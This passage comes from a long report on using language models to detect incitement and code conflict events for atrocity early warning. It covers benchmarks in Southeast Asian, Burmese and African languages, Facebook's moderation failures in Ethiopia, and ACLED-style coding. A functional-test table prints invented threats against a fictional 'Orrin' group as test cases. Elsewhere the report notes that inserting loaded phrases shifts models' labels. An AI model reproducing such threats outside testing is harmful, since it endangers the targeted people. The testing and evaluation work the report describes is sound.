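None of these tests scored incitement separately. The closest evidence comes from Paschalides and colleagues, who asked six cheap models to name the target of a text or the type of hateful conduct, such as a threat or dehumanisation. The best macro-F1 was 0.99 for the target and 0.54 for the conduct. A monitoring group can probably trust such models to sort posts by target, but the conduct score is too low to rely on them to pick out threats.

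### When models disagree

Models with similar scores can flag different posts. According to Patel and colleagues, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) found that moderation systems built on different language models judge hate speech inconsistently. A group that switches model providers could therefore see a rise in posts flagged as incitement that is due entirely to the new model.

*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) lists the verdicts of four moderation systems on 16 posts. All four gave the same verdict on only one post, but the researchers chose the posts to show how difficult the task is, so this rate is not typical. Some of the human labels are also doubtful. For example, a tweet reporting tear gas at a Hong Kong protest while the crowd calls for peace is labelled unsafe, because the dataset treated tweets about force as unsafe. Two of the systems called the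 tweet safe, which counted as an error.

Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the part of Bluesky's policy behind each decision. The open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 mostly cited the same rules when they agreed on a label, but often cited different ones when they disagreed. For posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. This kind of disagreement points to a gap in the policy, which its writers can close by stating which rule takes priority.

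### Common errors

Running two models and reviewing their disagreements will not catch the errors they share. Patel and colleagues examined tweets that all eight of their models got wrong. The models flagged quotations and news-style reports of antisemitism, and a typo of "likes" that resembled a slur. Wrongly flagging quotations is particularly harmful in atrocity monitoring because the people who quote incitement are often journalists, witnesses or members of the targeted group.

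Crude language causes many more false alarms. Tonneau and colleagues found that, among the 0.5% of tweets that classifiers rated most hateful, 38% were offensive but attacked no protected group. Models also misread slurs that a group has reclaimed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with only a policy in its prompt, wrongly flagged 14 of 23 non-hateful HateXplain posts that mentioned Black people. Badhe and Tiwari's learned rules reduced this to 8, which is still about a third of the posts.

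Missed calls for violence are harder to count, since a sample built from keywords or model scores leaves many of them out. Models do improve on word lists. The model Verma and colleagues used to select posts found violence-provoking tweets that contained none of the listed phrases. But a model has no basis for flagging a message that names neither the target nor the act, such as "See you all at the market on Thursday", unless someone supplies the context.

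Labels also shift with the wording of the prompt. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), models changed their hate speech labels when researchers assigned them different personality types. Such shifts may not show up in a model's overall score. When Paschalides and colleagues added a definition to one small model's prompt, almost a fifth of its labels changed, but its macro-F1 moved by less than a point. A group that tracks incitement over time should therefore keep the model and prompt fixed. If it has to change either, it should relabel some old posts and count how many labels differ.

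### Sending uncertain cases to people

Classifiers too inaccurate to delete posts can still usefully rank them for reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues ranked tweets with the best older classifier for each language and found about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2%. In a million tweets, reviewers would have to read 32,000 to find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in 22, compared with about one in 345 without the ranking.

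A large platform could pay for this. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in English would have cost Twitter an estimated 1.3% of its annual revenue. But a human rights group has to narrow the material first, for example by following only channels with a history of incitement.

Using models in sequence saves money. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol cost $1.18 per 1,000 short texts, and the cheapest hosted model cost 3 cents. When they sent GPT-6 Sol only the texts that a small, fast model had classified with the least confidence, accuracy improved on all three datasets they tried. OpenAI also uses small classifiers to select content for its slower reasoning model to examine.

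People should then review the posts on which models disagree, and those where a missing fact about the speaker or recent events could change the classification. A separate decision is how certain a model must be before anyone raises an alarm, which depends on how serious a false alarm or missed incitement would be.

To find out what the system misses, reviewers also need to read some posts that no model flagged. Tonneau and colleagues measured violent hate speech at one tweet in 4,000. At that rate, a random sample of a few hundred posts would very likely contain none, so the sample has to be much larger or focus on the places and days where violence is most likely.

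## Testing detection in languages with little training data

Nearly all the results in the previous section come from English posts. But many of the people most at risk of mass violence live in places where the main languages are low-resource, such as Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya or Somali. Researchers use this term for languages with little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models.

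Commercial priorities widen the gap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Facebook supported posts in 110 languages but could review content in only 70. Frances Haugen, the former employee who disclosed the company's internal documents, said that Facebook usually added a language during a crisis and could need a year to build even minimal moderation. Detection built on that schedule would not be ready until after the violence had begun.

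### What makes these languages hard

A language's script can make detection harder. Language models split text into units from a fixed vocabulary, and an article reposted by the AI Incident Database reported that some multilingual models lacked some of the characters used in Tigrinya, which has about 7 million speakers. Such a model replaces each missing character with the same "unknown" marker, so different words can become identical. Most current models avoid this by breaking unfamiliar characters into bytes, but this produces more units, which take more computation to process. Burmese not only has the two text encodings that hampered Facebook but also lacks consistent spaces between words, so software has to guess where each word ends.

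Social media users also mix languages in one sentence and write some languages in two scripts. In *AfriHate*, a collection of labelled tweets in 15 African languages, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) found that language identification tools were often inaccurate on such text. A monitoring system can therefore lose a post before any classifier processes it.

Meaning varies by region too. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Translation can hide such differences. One Amharic tweet in *AfriHate* is translated as "you are thief, renegade, and ravenous". "Ravenous" stands for an idiom about people who sell out for the sake of their stomachs, so the tweet accuses someone of treachery, not greed. A classifier given only the English translation could not recover that meaning.

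### Functional tests

A functional test checks one ability at a time. HateCheck, the English test set mentioned earlier, does this with short hateful and harmless statements that share much of their vocabulary. A model that relies on alarming words will wrongly flag the harmless ones. The invented cases below, about the Orrin minority from the market example, illustrate this.

| Ability | Test case | Correct label |
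|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | "We will burn every Orrin house." | Hateful |
| Reference to an earlier sentence | "The Orrin are back. They deserve to die." | Hateful |
| Negation | "No Orrin deserves to die." | Not hateful |
| Quotation that condemns | "Anyone who says 'Orrin are vermin' should be ashamed." | Not hateful |
| Swearing without a target group | "This damned rain has ruined the market." | Not hateful |

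HateCheck also tests how models classify reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Most test cases are templates, so researchers can insert different group names and check whether a model is equally accurate for each group.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, but not Burmese. The researchers translated 655 English templates covering 22 abilities with the help of language models, and native speakers corrected the results. Local experts chose the groups to insert into the templates. The final test set contains only cases that three native speakers checked and all agreed on.

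The table gives F1 scores for nine of the twelve models. Where there are two numbers, the second is the score after fine-tuning on social media data that included about 5,000 labelled posts in each of these languages.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Gemini | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
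| Gemma | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.89 |
| SEA-LION | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.82 |
| Qwen | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.68 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.80 |
| Llama 8B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| Llama 3B | 0.67 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.74 → 0.78 |
| Pangea | 0.68 → 0.65 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.66 | 0.74 → 0.83 |

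Before fine-tuning, the twelve models scored lowest on average in Tagalog and highest in Vietnamese. After fine-tuning, the open-weight Gemma slightly outscored o3 in Thai and Vietnamese. Fine-tuning made some models worse in Indonesian, where fewer than a third of the training posts were hateful.

Before fine-tuning, most models detected direct threats and slurs well. They did worst on counter-speech that quotes or mentions hateful language to condemn it, and also struggled with negation. Fine-tuning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. The English tests had shown the same problem with quotations.

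These scores are dated. GPT-6 Sol reached 0.98 on the English HateCheck, and current models would probably beat o3 in the Southeast Asian languages too. But the test cases are easier than real posts in some ways. They are short and unambiguous, and about two-thirds are hateful. The researchers also deliberately left out code-switching (mixing languages), though they call it a frequent way of evading moderation.

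### Results for Burmese

Before Myanmar's 2020 election, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues recruited eight Burmese speakers in the country to label Facebook posts (*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, 2022). The researchers combined two lists of hate terms, one with 72 entries and one with 88. Only two entries matched exactly, which suggests that either list alone would have missed a lot. They searched public pages and groups for the terms and had 5,646 posts after removing duplicates. The annotators judged 225 of these (4%) hateful.

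Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of posts in the first round and 93% by the fourth, after discussing their disagreements. They labelled 100 posts a day during training. At that pace, one person would need about 70 days to finish the labelling and would find roughly three hateful posts a day.

The best classifier was fastText, a small, fast program that learns from words and word fragments. Its F1 was 0.69, but this appears to be an average of separate scores for hateful and harmless posts. Another classifier in the same test scored 0.49, exactly what a program that never flags anything would score on such an average. If the 0.69 is such an average, fastText caught only about a quarter of the hateful posts. With oversampling, which repeats the rare examples during training, its F1 rose to 0.92. That figure may be too high, because if the researchers repeated posts before setting aside the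 test data, copies of the same post could be in both the training and test sets. Their description doesn't rule this out.

Kyaw, Thu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hate Speech Classification in Myanmar Language through Lexicon-Based Filtering*, also used fastText. They collected and labelled Facebook posts, built a dictionary of hate terms from them, and used it to shorten long sentences for training. Their best accuracy was 0.771, and they report that the dictionary notably improved accuracy.

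This shows that a lexicon can help a simple classifier in Burmese. However, accuracy means little without the base rate, so it does not show how much hate speech the classifier would catch. A later benchmark lists the dataset as having nine labels, and an accuracy of 0.771 would be much more impressive for a choice among nine labels than between two. The figure also does not carry over to live monitoring. If the classifier were right 77.1% of the time on both hateful and harmless posts, and one post in 100 were hateful, only about 3% of the posts it flagged would be hateful.

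*BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence on how well larger models handle Burmese. It tested models on seven tasks, including translation, reasoning and 400 items from Kyaw's hate speech data. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 51.6 overall, GPT-5 66.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.4. The paper reports that the best open-weight model is about 18 points behind the best commercial one, but in its separate table of reasoning models, the open-weight Qwen 3 scores 66.4, only 6 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. A group that must use an open-weight model to keep sensitive posts on its own machines would therefore have lost much less performance than the paper suggests.

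The benchmark gives no usable separate score for hate speech. Its toxicity detection column follows the models' averages on the other tasks so closely that it may be a misplaced summary. The benchmark also covers only standard Burmese, not Rakhine, the variety spoken in the state where the 2017 campaign took place. There appears to be no public hate speech test for Rakhine or Rohingya.

### Results for African languages

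*AfriHate* gives clearer evidence because, for most of its languages, native speakers labelled thousands of tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral. Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L, a small model built for African languages, on the combined training data from all 15 languages. They compared it with GPT-4o, prompted with definitions and 20 labelled examples. The table shows F1 for only the hateful class in five languages from countries with recent or past mass violence.

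| Language | Fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L | GPT-4o with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Oromo | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Tigrinya | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Somali | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Fine-tuning helped most in Tigrinya, which had 2,940 hateful tweets. GPT-4o did better than the fine-tuned model in Somali, which had only 388. The gap was larger in Yorùbá, which had 150. GPT-4o scored 0.53 there and the fine-tuned model scored 0.12. A small classifier needs enough examples of the rare class, however many labeled examples it has in total. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples raised its average score across all the languages and classes from 0.63 to 0.72.

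Two features of the data limit what these scores mean for atrocity warning. *AfriHate* counts politics as a target of hate, alongside ethnicity and religion, and politics was the most common target in all five languages. The scores therefore partly measure the detection of political hostility, although party and ethnicity overlap in Ethiopia. The annotators also agreed less in Tigrinya and Somali (a kappa of 0.46) than in Kinyarwanda (0.81).

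*AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) adapted models of this type to African social media text and used *AfriHate* as one of its tests. Newer models improved so much in Burmese that GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, is a poor guide to what a 2026 model could do in Tigrinya.

### Ethiopia during the Tigray war

War broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ruled the northern region of Tigray. In a statement the following June, Facebook (2021) reported that it could automatically identify hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, the country's two most widely used languages. That November, Meta's *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (2021) added that staff could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. Neither statement mentioned automatic detection for Somali or Tigrinya.

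Other accounts conflict with this. Media Matters, a US media watchdog, cites a Vice News report that an internal audit in 2020 found no automatic detection in Amharic or Oromo. According to Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, leaked documents showed that Facebook's algorithm could not adequately detect harmful posts in either language. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Ethiopia still lacked hate speech classifiers in late 2021. Most likely, Facebook introduced classifiers during the war that worked badly. Facebook said it removed 87,000 pieces of hate speech in the year to March 2021 and found 89% of them before anyone reported them. Like its figures for Myanmar, this does not measure recall.

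User reports did not make up for weak detection. According to internal documents described in another article in the AI Incident Database, few reports came from Ethiopia because the interface was confusing, digital literacy was poor and local languages lacked support.

Even repeated reports to Meta could fail. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) describes posts that gave the name, photo and workplace of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor, and alleged he was linked to the TPLF. His son Abrham reported them repeatedly. On 3 November 2021, a few weeks after the posts spread, attackers killed the professor outside his home. Such posts, like the names RTLM read out, can lead to killings even when they contain no slur or call to violence.

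### What the advertisement tests found

Outsiders can test a platform's detection without publishing hate speech by submitting it as advertising, which Facebook reviews before it appears. *‘Now is the time to kill’*, a 2022 investigation by the campaign group Global Witness and its partners, used 12 real Amharic posts as test advertisements, four against each of Ethiopia's three main ethnic groups. Some called for people to be killed or starved, and none used coded language. Users had already reported all of them to Facebook, which had removed seven. The investigators scheduled the advertisements for a future date and deleted them after Facebook decided whether to approve them.

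Facebook approved all 12. After the company conceded that it should have rejected them, the investigators submitted two more, which it approved within hours. Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023) describes this test alongside similar ones elsewhere.

| Place and language | Content | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, Burmese | Incitement against the Rohingya | 8 | 8 |
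| Ethiopia, Amharic | Ethnic incitement | 14 | 14 |
| Kenya, Swahili | Ethnic incitement | 10 | 10 |
| Kenya, English | Ethnic incitement | 10 | 10, after edits |
| Norway, Norwegian and English | Hate speech and disinformation | 12 | 12 |
| United States, English | Death threats to election workers | 10 | 9 |
| United States, Spanish | Death threats to election workers | 10 | 6 |

Meta objected that some of the tests used small samples, but this is a weak defence for Ethiopia, where Facebook approved all 14 advertisements. If Facebook rejected even a quarter of such advertisements, it would approve 14 in a row less than 2% of the time. Meta also objected that it can review advertisements again after they go live, which is fair because the tests stopped before that stage.

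The tests show that Facebook's review of advertisements missed blatant incitement in several countries, but not how much of the failure in Ethiopia came from poor handling of Amharic. Facebook also approved nine of ten death threats in American English, the language its systems presumably handled best. In Kenya, it first rejected the English advertisements for bad grammar and swearing, then approved them after the investigators corrected both but left in the calls to violence. The Ethiopian advertisements were images of text, so Facebook's software had to extract the Amharic before classifying it. The tests also predate the AI systems Meta began to deploy in 2026.

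### Translate, classify directly or fine-tune

A monitoring group that works in one of these languages has three options. None of the studies above tested all three on the same posts, so the evidence for choosing among them is indirect.

Translating posts into English before classifying them requires no labelled posts in the original language to start, and it lets staff who don't know the language read what the system flags. Translation has also improved quickly. On *BURMESE-SAN*'s translation task, which covers both directions between English and Burmese, GPT-4o scored 79 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90. But the task doesn't use hateful posts, and fluent translations tend to lose slang, altered spellings and slurs. Translation also adds a processing step for every post, and anyone who reads only the English can't see errors made in that step.

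Classifying the original text rather than a translation preserves slurs and their spelling. With a current model, this is usually the better starting point if a native speaker writes the lexicon entries and about 20 labelled examples for the prompt. The main cost is the charge for each post, and the speaker's work takes a few days. Asking the model for a translation alongside the label lets other staff follow the decision, while the label is still based on the original text.

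Fine-tuning takes the most work at the start. *AfriHate*'s Amharic training set has 3,467 tweets, each labelled by four people. If each person labels 100 tweets a day, that takes nearly 140 person-days, not counting recruitment and training. Commercial crowdsourcing sites had no annotators for these languages, so the researchers had to find and train native speakers themselves. Once the labelling is done, a group can train a small model that is cheap to run on its own machines. It can reduce the labelling by combining its own labels with a public collection, because in most of *AfriHate*'s 15 languages, a model trained on all of them together did better than one trained on that language alone. *AfriHate* warns against using models built on its data for automatic removal, and recommends that native or near-native speakers check the output.

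### A minimum test before trusting a model

A small organisation can learn a lot from a few hundred texts. Two native speakers, preferably from different communities, could do the following in about two weeks:

1. **Check comprehension.** Have the model translate and explain 30 recent posts that contain slang, slurs or mixed languages. If it misunderstands more than a few, direct classification is unlikely to work either.
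2. **Write 100 functional cases,** ten for each of ten abilities. Include direct threats, implied blame, negation, quotation, harmless uses of a slur, code-switching and deliberate misspellings.
3. **Change what shouldn't matter.** Rewrite 20 cases in another script, encoding or dialect, and swap the names of the groups in 20 more. The labels should stay the same.
4. **Label real posts.** Collect 50 that both speakers consider hateful or inciting and 250 drawn at random from the channels the group follows. Run the model on the original text and on a translation.
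5. **Count errors separately** for each ability, language and targeted group, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

The group should decide which errors it will accept before it sees the results. A model that wrongly flags quotations can still sort posts for human reviewers, but the group should not use a model that misses plain calls to kill for any screening. The group can use the random posts to estimate how much work false alarms would create. Ten false alarms among 250 random posts would mean about 400 in every 10,000.

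A test this small can identify a bad model more reliably than it can confirm that a model is good. If a model catches 45 of the 50 hateful posts, its true recall on similar posts could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The result also goes out of date. Nkemelu and colleagues saw new hate terms appear quickly as political and social concerns changed, so the speakers should add new cases every few months and repeat the whole test whenever the provider changes the model.

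## Turning reports of violence into event records

The militia commander's post about the Orrin market was most alarming the day after a killing, but a classifier can take the killing into account only if someone has recorded it. Forecasters also need such records, and researchers call the work of making them event coding. For each news or field report, a coder fills in fixed fields such as the actors, the place and the number of deaths.

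Language models can fill in most of these fields from a news article. In published tests, they were worst at identifying the armed groups involved, and small models sometimes confused battles with attacks on civilians, the distinction that matters most for atrocity warning.

### How ACLED's researchers work

ACLED employs about 200 regional experts, according to *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test of automated coding. ACLED publishes more than 375,000 events a year from over 5,000 sources. Every week its researchers check fixed lists of sources and code the events they find. ACLED (2023) describes three rounds of human review. Researchers recheck their own records, a manager compares records across the region, and a final reviewer looks for inconsistencies between regions. Software then checks the formatting.

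ACLED defines an event by its actors, a named place and a single day, so five days of fighting in one town become five events. Each event has one of six types: battles, violence against civilians, explosions and remote violence, riots, protests, or strategic developments such as mass arrests and peace talks. If several kinds of violence occur in the same incident, researchers normally record only the type that ranks highest. For example, an airstrike during a ground battle counts as part of the battle.

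Reports are often vague, so researchers follow fixed rules for turning words into numbers. "Dozens" of deaths becomes 12 and "hundreds" becomes 100. "Several" becomes 3 or 10, depending on the scale of the attack. "Casualties" becomes 0 because the word may refer only to injuries. When sources disagree, the researcher enters the lowest figure until a better one appears. Dates and places have precision codes from 1 (exact) to 3 (rough). ACLED still warns that death counts are usually the most biased and least accurate part of conflict reporting.

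If nobody knows who carried out an attack, the ACLED researcher enters "Unidentified Armed Group". When a group later claims responsibility, ACLED corrects the record under the same identification number, which overwrites the old version. Developers of a warning system should therefore keep dated copies of the data it used, or they may test it on facts that nobody knew at the time.

### One report and two possible records

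In this invented example, a local radio station reports: "Soldiers entered the village of Maro on Tuesday. Residents say the soldiers took Orrin men from their homes and killed dozens. The army says it killed 40 members of the Orrin Front, a rebel group, in a gun battle and lost nobody."

| Field | If the army is right | If the residents are right |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Tuesday, precision 1 | Tuesday, precision 1 |
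| Place | Maro, precision 1 | Maro, precision 1 |
| Actor 1 | Military forces | Military forces |
| Actor 2 | Orrin Front | Civilians, with the Orrin as an associated group |
| Event type | Battle (armed clash) | Violence against civilians (attack) |
| Civilian targeting | Blank | "Civilians targeted" |
| Deaths | 12 | 12 |

Both records list 12 deaths, because 12 (from "dozens") is lower than the army's 40. The event type depends on whether the men could defend themselves. Even if they were rebels, ACLED counts the shooting as violence against civilians if they had been captured and no longer had weapons when soldiers shot them.

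If soldiers instead fought the rebels at dawn and then separately killed unarmed villagers, the researcher should enter two events. If villagers died in the crossfire, the researcher enters only a battle, includes their deaths in its total, leaves the civilian targeting field blank, and mentions the villagers only in the written notes.

Suppose the army does the same in 50 villages within a year and kills 40 unarmed men in each. The total of 2,000 deaths is twice the threshold for a mass killing. A search for attacks on civilians finds none of these if coders accept the army's version every time. If they accept the residents' version, the search finds all 50 attacks but only 600 deaths, which is below the threshold until better counts arrive.

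A warning system should therefore use the civilian targeting field and also look for reported battles in which one side suffers all the losses, as in the army's account of Maro. RTLM's broadcast about more than 100 dead *inkotanyi* in a mosque would have fitted the same pattern. ACLED's records give only a total number of deaths, so finding the losses on each side requires searching the notes or the original reports, which a language model could do quickly.

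### What language models can extract

Semnani and colleagues, some of whom work at ACLED, tested models on full news articles in 20 languages. They removed details from ACLED's records that its researchers had taken from maps or other sources, so that each article contained everything needed for its record. They compared GPT-4o, given instructions but no training examples, with smaller models they had trained on ACLED's records. The table shows F1 scores.

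| Task | GPT-4o | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event (25 types) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Details such as place and deaths | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Actors involved | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| All of these together | 0.58 | 0.78 |

To identify an actor, a model had to choose from a list of 10,707 groups and categories, each with a short description. The trained models did well on actors they had seen in training, but none scored above 0.13 on actors they had not seen. The best score on unseen actors was 0.30, from a system using GPT-4o. This is a serious weakness for early warning because the next attack may come from a newly formed militia.

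GPT-4o identified event types better than the trained models in Burmese (0.71 against 0.69) and Somali (0.80 against 0.75). Semnani and colleagues concluded that the best models could perhaps help people monitor news in many languages, but not replace them, and that performance in Burmese and Somali still lagged. Current models would probably do better.

Training a model may not take much data. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on 214 articles almost matched GPT-4o on the complete task. ACLED prohibits using its data to train or test AI systems that would create a substitute for its own service, even in academic work. A group that wants to train a model on ACLED's records should ask ACLED first, or code a few hundred articles itself. ACLED also states that its data "can't be replicated by AI". It has an interest in making that claim, but the 2025 results support it for the models tested.

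Detailed coding rules help, though models don't always apply them consistently. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters on a scheme with 15 types of action. The scheme requires close attention to wording. For example, it codes a prisoner's announcement of a hunger strike as a threat, the strike itself as a protest, and ending the strike after negotiations as yielding.

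The models' average macro-F1 was 0.46 when they were given only the category names. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.63, but an older system with hand-written rules for this task scored 0.82. Reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21% of the models' answers, even though the definitions stayed the same.

### Translation and duplicates

As with posts, a model can code an article in its original language and supply a translation for reviewers. The record should also keep the original words for the victims and the number of deaths, because a translator may have to choose between "fighters" and "young men", and that choice can determine the event type.

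Removing duplicates is harder to judge. A second article might report that troops killed 40 people "near Maro" on Wednesday, when Wednesday is the day the journalist heard about it. If a coder enters both articles as separate events, the death toll will be too high, but a program that merges every report from the same district and week may combine two massacres into one. ACLED reduces the problem by keeping standard lists of actors and places, so a militia with several names has a single entry.

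A language model could compare new reports with existing records and suggest possible matches, giving the date, place and actors for each. For any event with many deaths, a person should make the final decision on whether the reports match. Semnani and colleagues didn't test matching across articles, though they called it essential for analysing events in aggregate.

### Battles and attacks on civilians in Nigeria and Cameroon

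*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) is the most detailed study of how models make this distinction. It tested how four general open-weight models of three to seven billion parameters classified 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into ACLED's six event types.

They also built two specialised models from 81,104 African events in ACLED's data. AfroConfliBERT is based on ConfliBERT, a small language model made for text about political conflict, and AfroConfliLLAMA is based on Llama. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Cameroon and the second for Nigeria.

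| Model | Accuracy | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.62 / 0.65 | 18.3% / 11.2% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 / 0.79 | 10.3% / 6.1% | 0% / 0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.66 / 0.76 | 4.1% / 1.2% | 1.7% / 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 / 0.79 | 4.7% / 0.7% | 1.7% / 1.1% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.6% / 1.0% | 0.3% / 0% |
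| AfroConfliLLAMA | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0.8% / 0.4% |

Gemma labelled 62 of Cameroon's 339 battles (18.29%) as violence against civilians but never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. ACLED's "battle" category is not a legal judgment and can include civilian deaths, so Muki and Owolabi go too far when they describe Gemma's errors as condemning legitimate combat. In a warning system, these errors would cause false alarms, which are less dangerous than recording massacres as battles.

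Adding examples to the prompt made the models label more attacks on civilians as battles, which is an important error. With three examples of each event type, Gemma mislabelled only 22 of Cameroon's battles, but it labelled 9 of the 362 attacks on civilians as battles. Llama went from 0 such errors to 15. A group that looked only at the total number of errors might think the prompt had improved, even though the model now missed more attacks on civilians.

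#### Loaded phrases

Muki and Owolabi also inserted loaded phrases into the descriptions and counted how often the label changed. In their headline result, adding "violating human rights" to descriptions of events in Cameroon changed the label in 66.7% of trials. There were only six trials, probably one event given to all six models, so the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 96%. Neutral edits, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday", changed 12.2% of labels for Cameroon.

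The results for Nigeria are more reliable. "Unprovoked" changed 21% of labels in 114 trials and "using excessive force" changed 19%, compared with 4% for neutral edits. OLMo was the least stable model and changed 34% of its labels when such phrases appeared. AfroConfliBERT changed 8% in Nigeria and none in Cameroon.

Some of the changes may be correct, because "unprovoked" suggests that only one side used violence, and ACLED has a category called "excessive force against protesters". But anyone writing a press release can add such words, so a model that responds strongly to them is easy to manipulate.

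The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. When Mistral changed a label, its explanation usually gave a new reason but mentioned the inserted phrase in only 8% of cases.

#### Bias by type of actor

The study's claim about bias towards governments needs more caution. In Nigeria, the two specialised models labelled events involving state forces as violence against civilians 31 and 32 percentage points less often than events involving other armed groups. (The abstract gives 36.5%, close to the result for the unadapted Llama.) Muki and Owolabi treat this gap as bias, but their measure doesn't account for what happened in the events. If rebels and militias attacked civilians more often than state forces did, a perfect classifier would also show a gap.

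A better measure is the share of real attacks on civilians that each model recognised. In Nigeria, Mistral's share was 22.5 percentage points lower for attacks by state forces than for attacks by other groups, and OLMo's was 12.5 points lower. The gap was 6.6 points for AfroConfliLLAMA and 4 points for AfroConfliBERT, though AfroConfliBERT's gap could be due to chance. Some bias remained after specialised training, but much less than the abstract implies. Even a small gap matters where the army is the likely perpetrator, as it was in Myanmar.

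#### How far the results apply

Muki and Owolabi chose small models because these are cheap to run, and they tested no frontier model. Their results show what a group risks by running a small model without adapting it, but are weak evidence about the systems available at the end of 2026.

The specialised models' scores probably overstate how well they would do in ordinary use. All six models classified ACLED's notes, which are short English summaries that its researchers write when they code an event. A researcher who has classed an event as a battle is likely to write that soldiers and rebels "clashed", and that word makes the category easy to identify. The specialised models had also trained on data from the same source. In 8 of 20 events analysed closely, the part of the text that most influenced AfroConfliBERT was a punctuation mark, so it may have learned the format of the notes as well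 as their content. A raw report such as the one from Maro would be a much harder test.

Even on these clean summaries, getting above 80% accuracy in Cameroon with the general models would have required people to review about 47% of the cases.

### Asking a chatbot how many people died

Extracting a death toll from a report is a different task from generating one without a source text. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes. The estimates were 34% (±11 points) lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the group under attack. Responses in the attacker's language were also more likely to contain a denial that the strike had happened or a description of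 an attack by the other side.

A simpler test of GPT-4 showed the same trend. The higher figures weren't more accurate, since the estimates in both languages exceeded the death tolls in Arabic news reports from the days after each strike. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model confused the strikes with better-known attacks that killed more people. Both models are now old, and the study covers only two conflicts, but coders should still always give the model the report and include the sentence that contains the number in the record.

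Language models can miss contradictions even in documents they are given. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which models answered questions from texts that contained contradictory statements. With about 1,000 words of text, they almost always gave one answer and did not mention the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discouraged them from pointing out the conflict. Without that instruction, they pointed out more contradictions but still missed a large majority.

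### Checking the records

A monitoring group should therefore process the army's statement and the residents' account of Maro separately. A program can then compare the two records field by field and send the disagreement about the victims to a person. If the model reads both accounts at once, its record may include only one version, with no sign that the other existed.

To test for bias, the group can swap the actors in a few dozen reports, so that rebels enter Maro instead of soldiers. If the victims are unarmed in both versions, the event type should stay the same. The swap doesn't work for events whose type depends on the actor. When police detain someone through the normal courts, ACLED may record an arrest, but it treats the same act by a rebel group as an abduction. The group should also make neutral edits and reverse the order of the codebook to find out how often labels change when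 they shouldn't.

None of these tests can show whether a record is true, so people who know the country have to check a sample against the original reports. They should concentrate on events labelled as battles, where attacks on civilians are easiest to miss. If they check 300 of these events chosen at random and find no attacks on civilians, such attacks probably make up less than 1% of all events labelled as battles. They should also check every battle in which only one side lost people, however confident the model was.

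## Forecasting where mass killing will begin

Event records show where armed groups have already killed civilians. Forecasters combine these records with other data to estimate where large-scale killing will begin next. Statistical systems have done this for more than a decade, so a language model is useful only if it outperforms them or improves their forecasts. In published tests, language models have mostly failed to beat simple formulas. Nearly all of those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the tests don't show what current models could do.

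### How the Early Warning Project ranks countries

Ulfelder (2011), in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, argued that statistical models should warn of genocide more accurately than experts do, though never sharply enough to pinpoint where to act. The Early Warning Project has published such a model's results every year since 2014. It produces its ranking in five steps:

1. Staff keep a list of mass killings and the year each one began.
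2. For every country with more than 500,000 people, they gather about 30 public variables, with records going back to at least 1960.
3. A statistical model learns which values were typical of countries in the year or two before a mass killing began.
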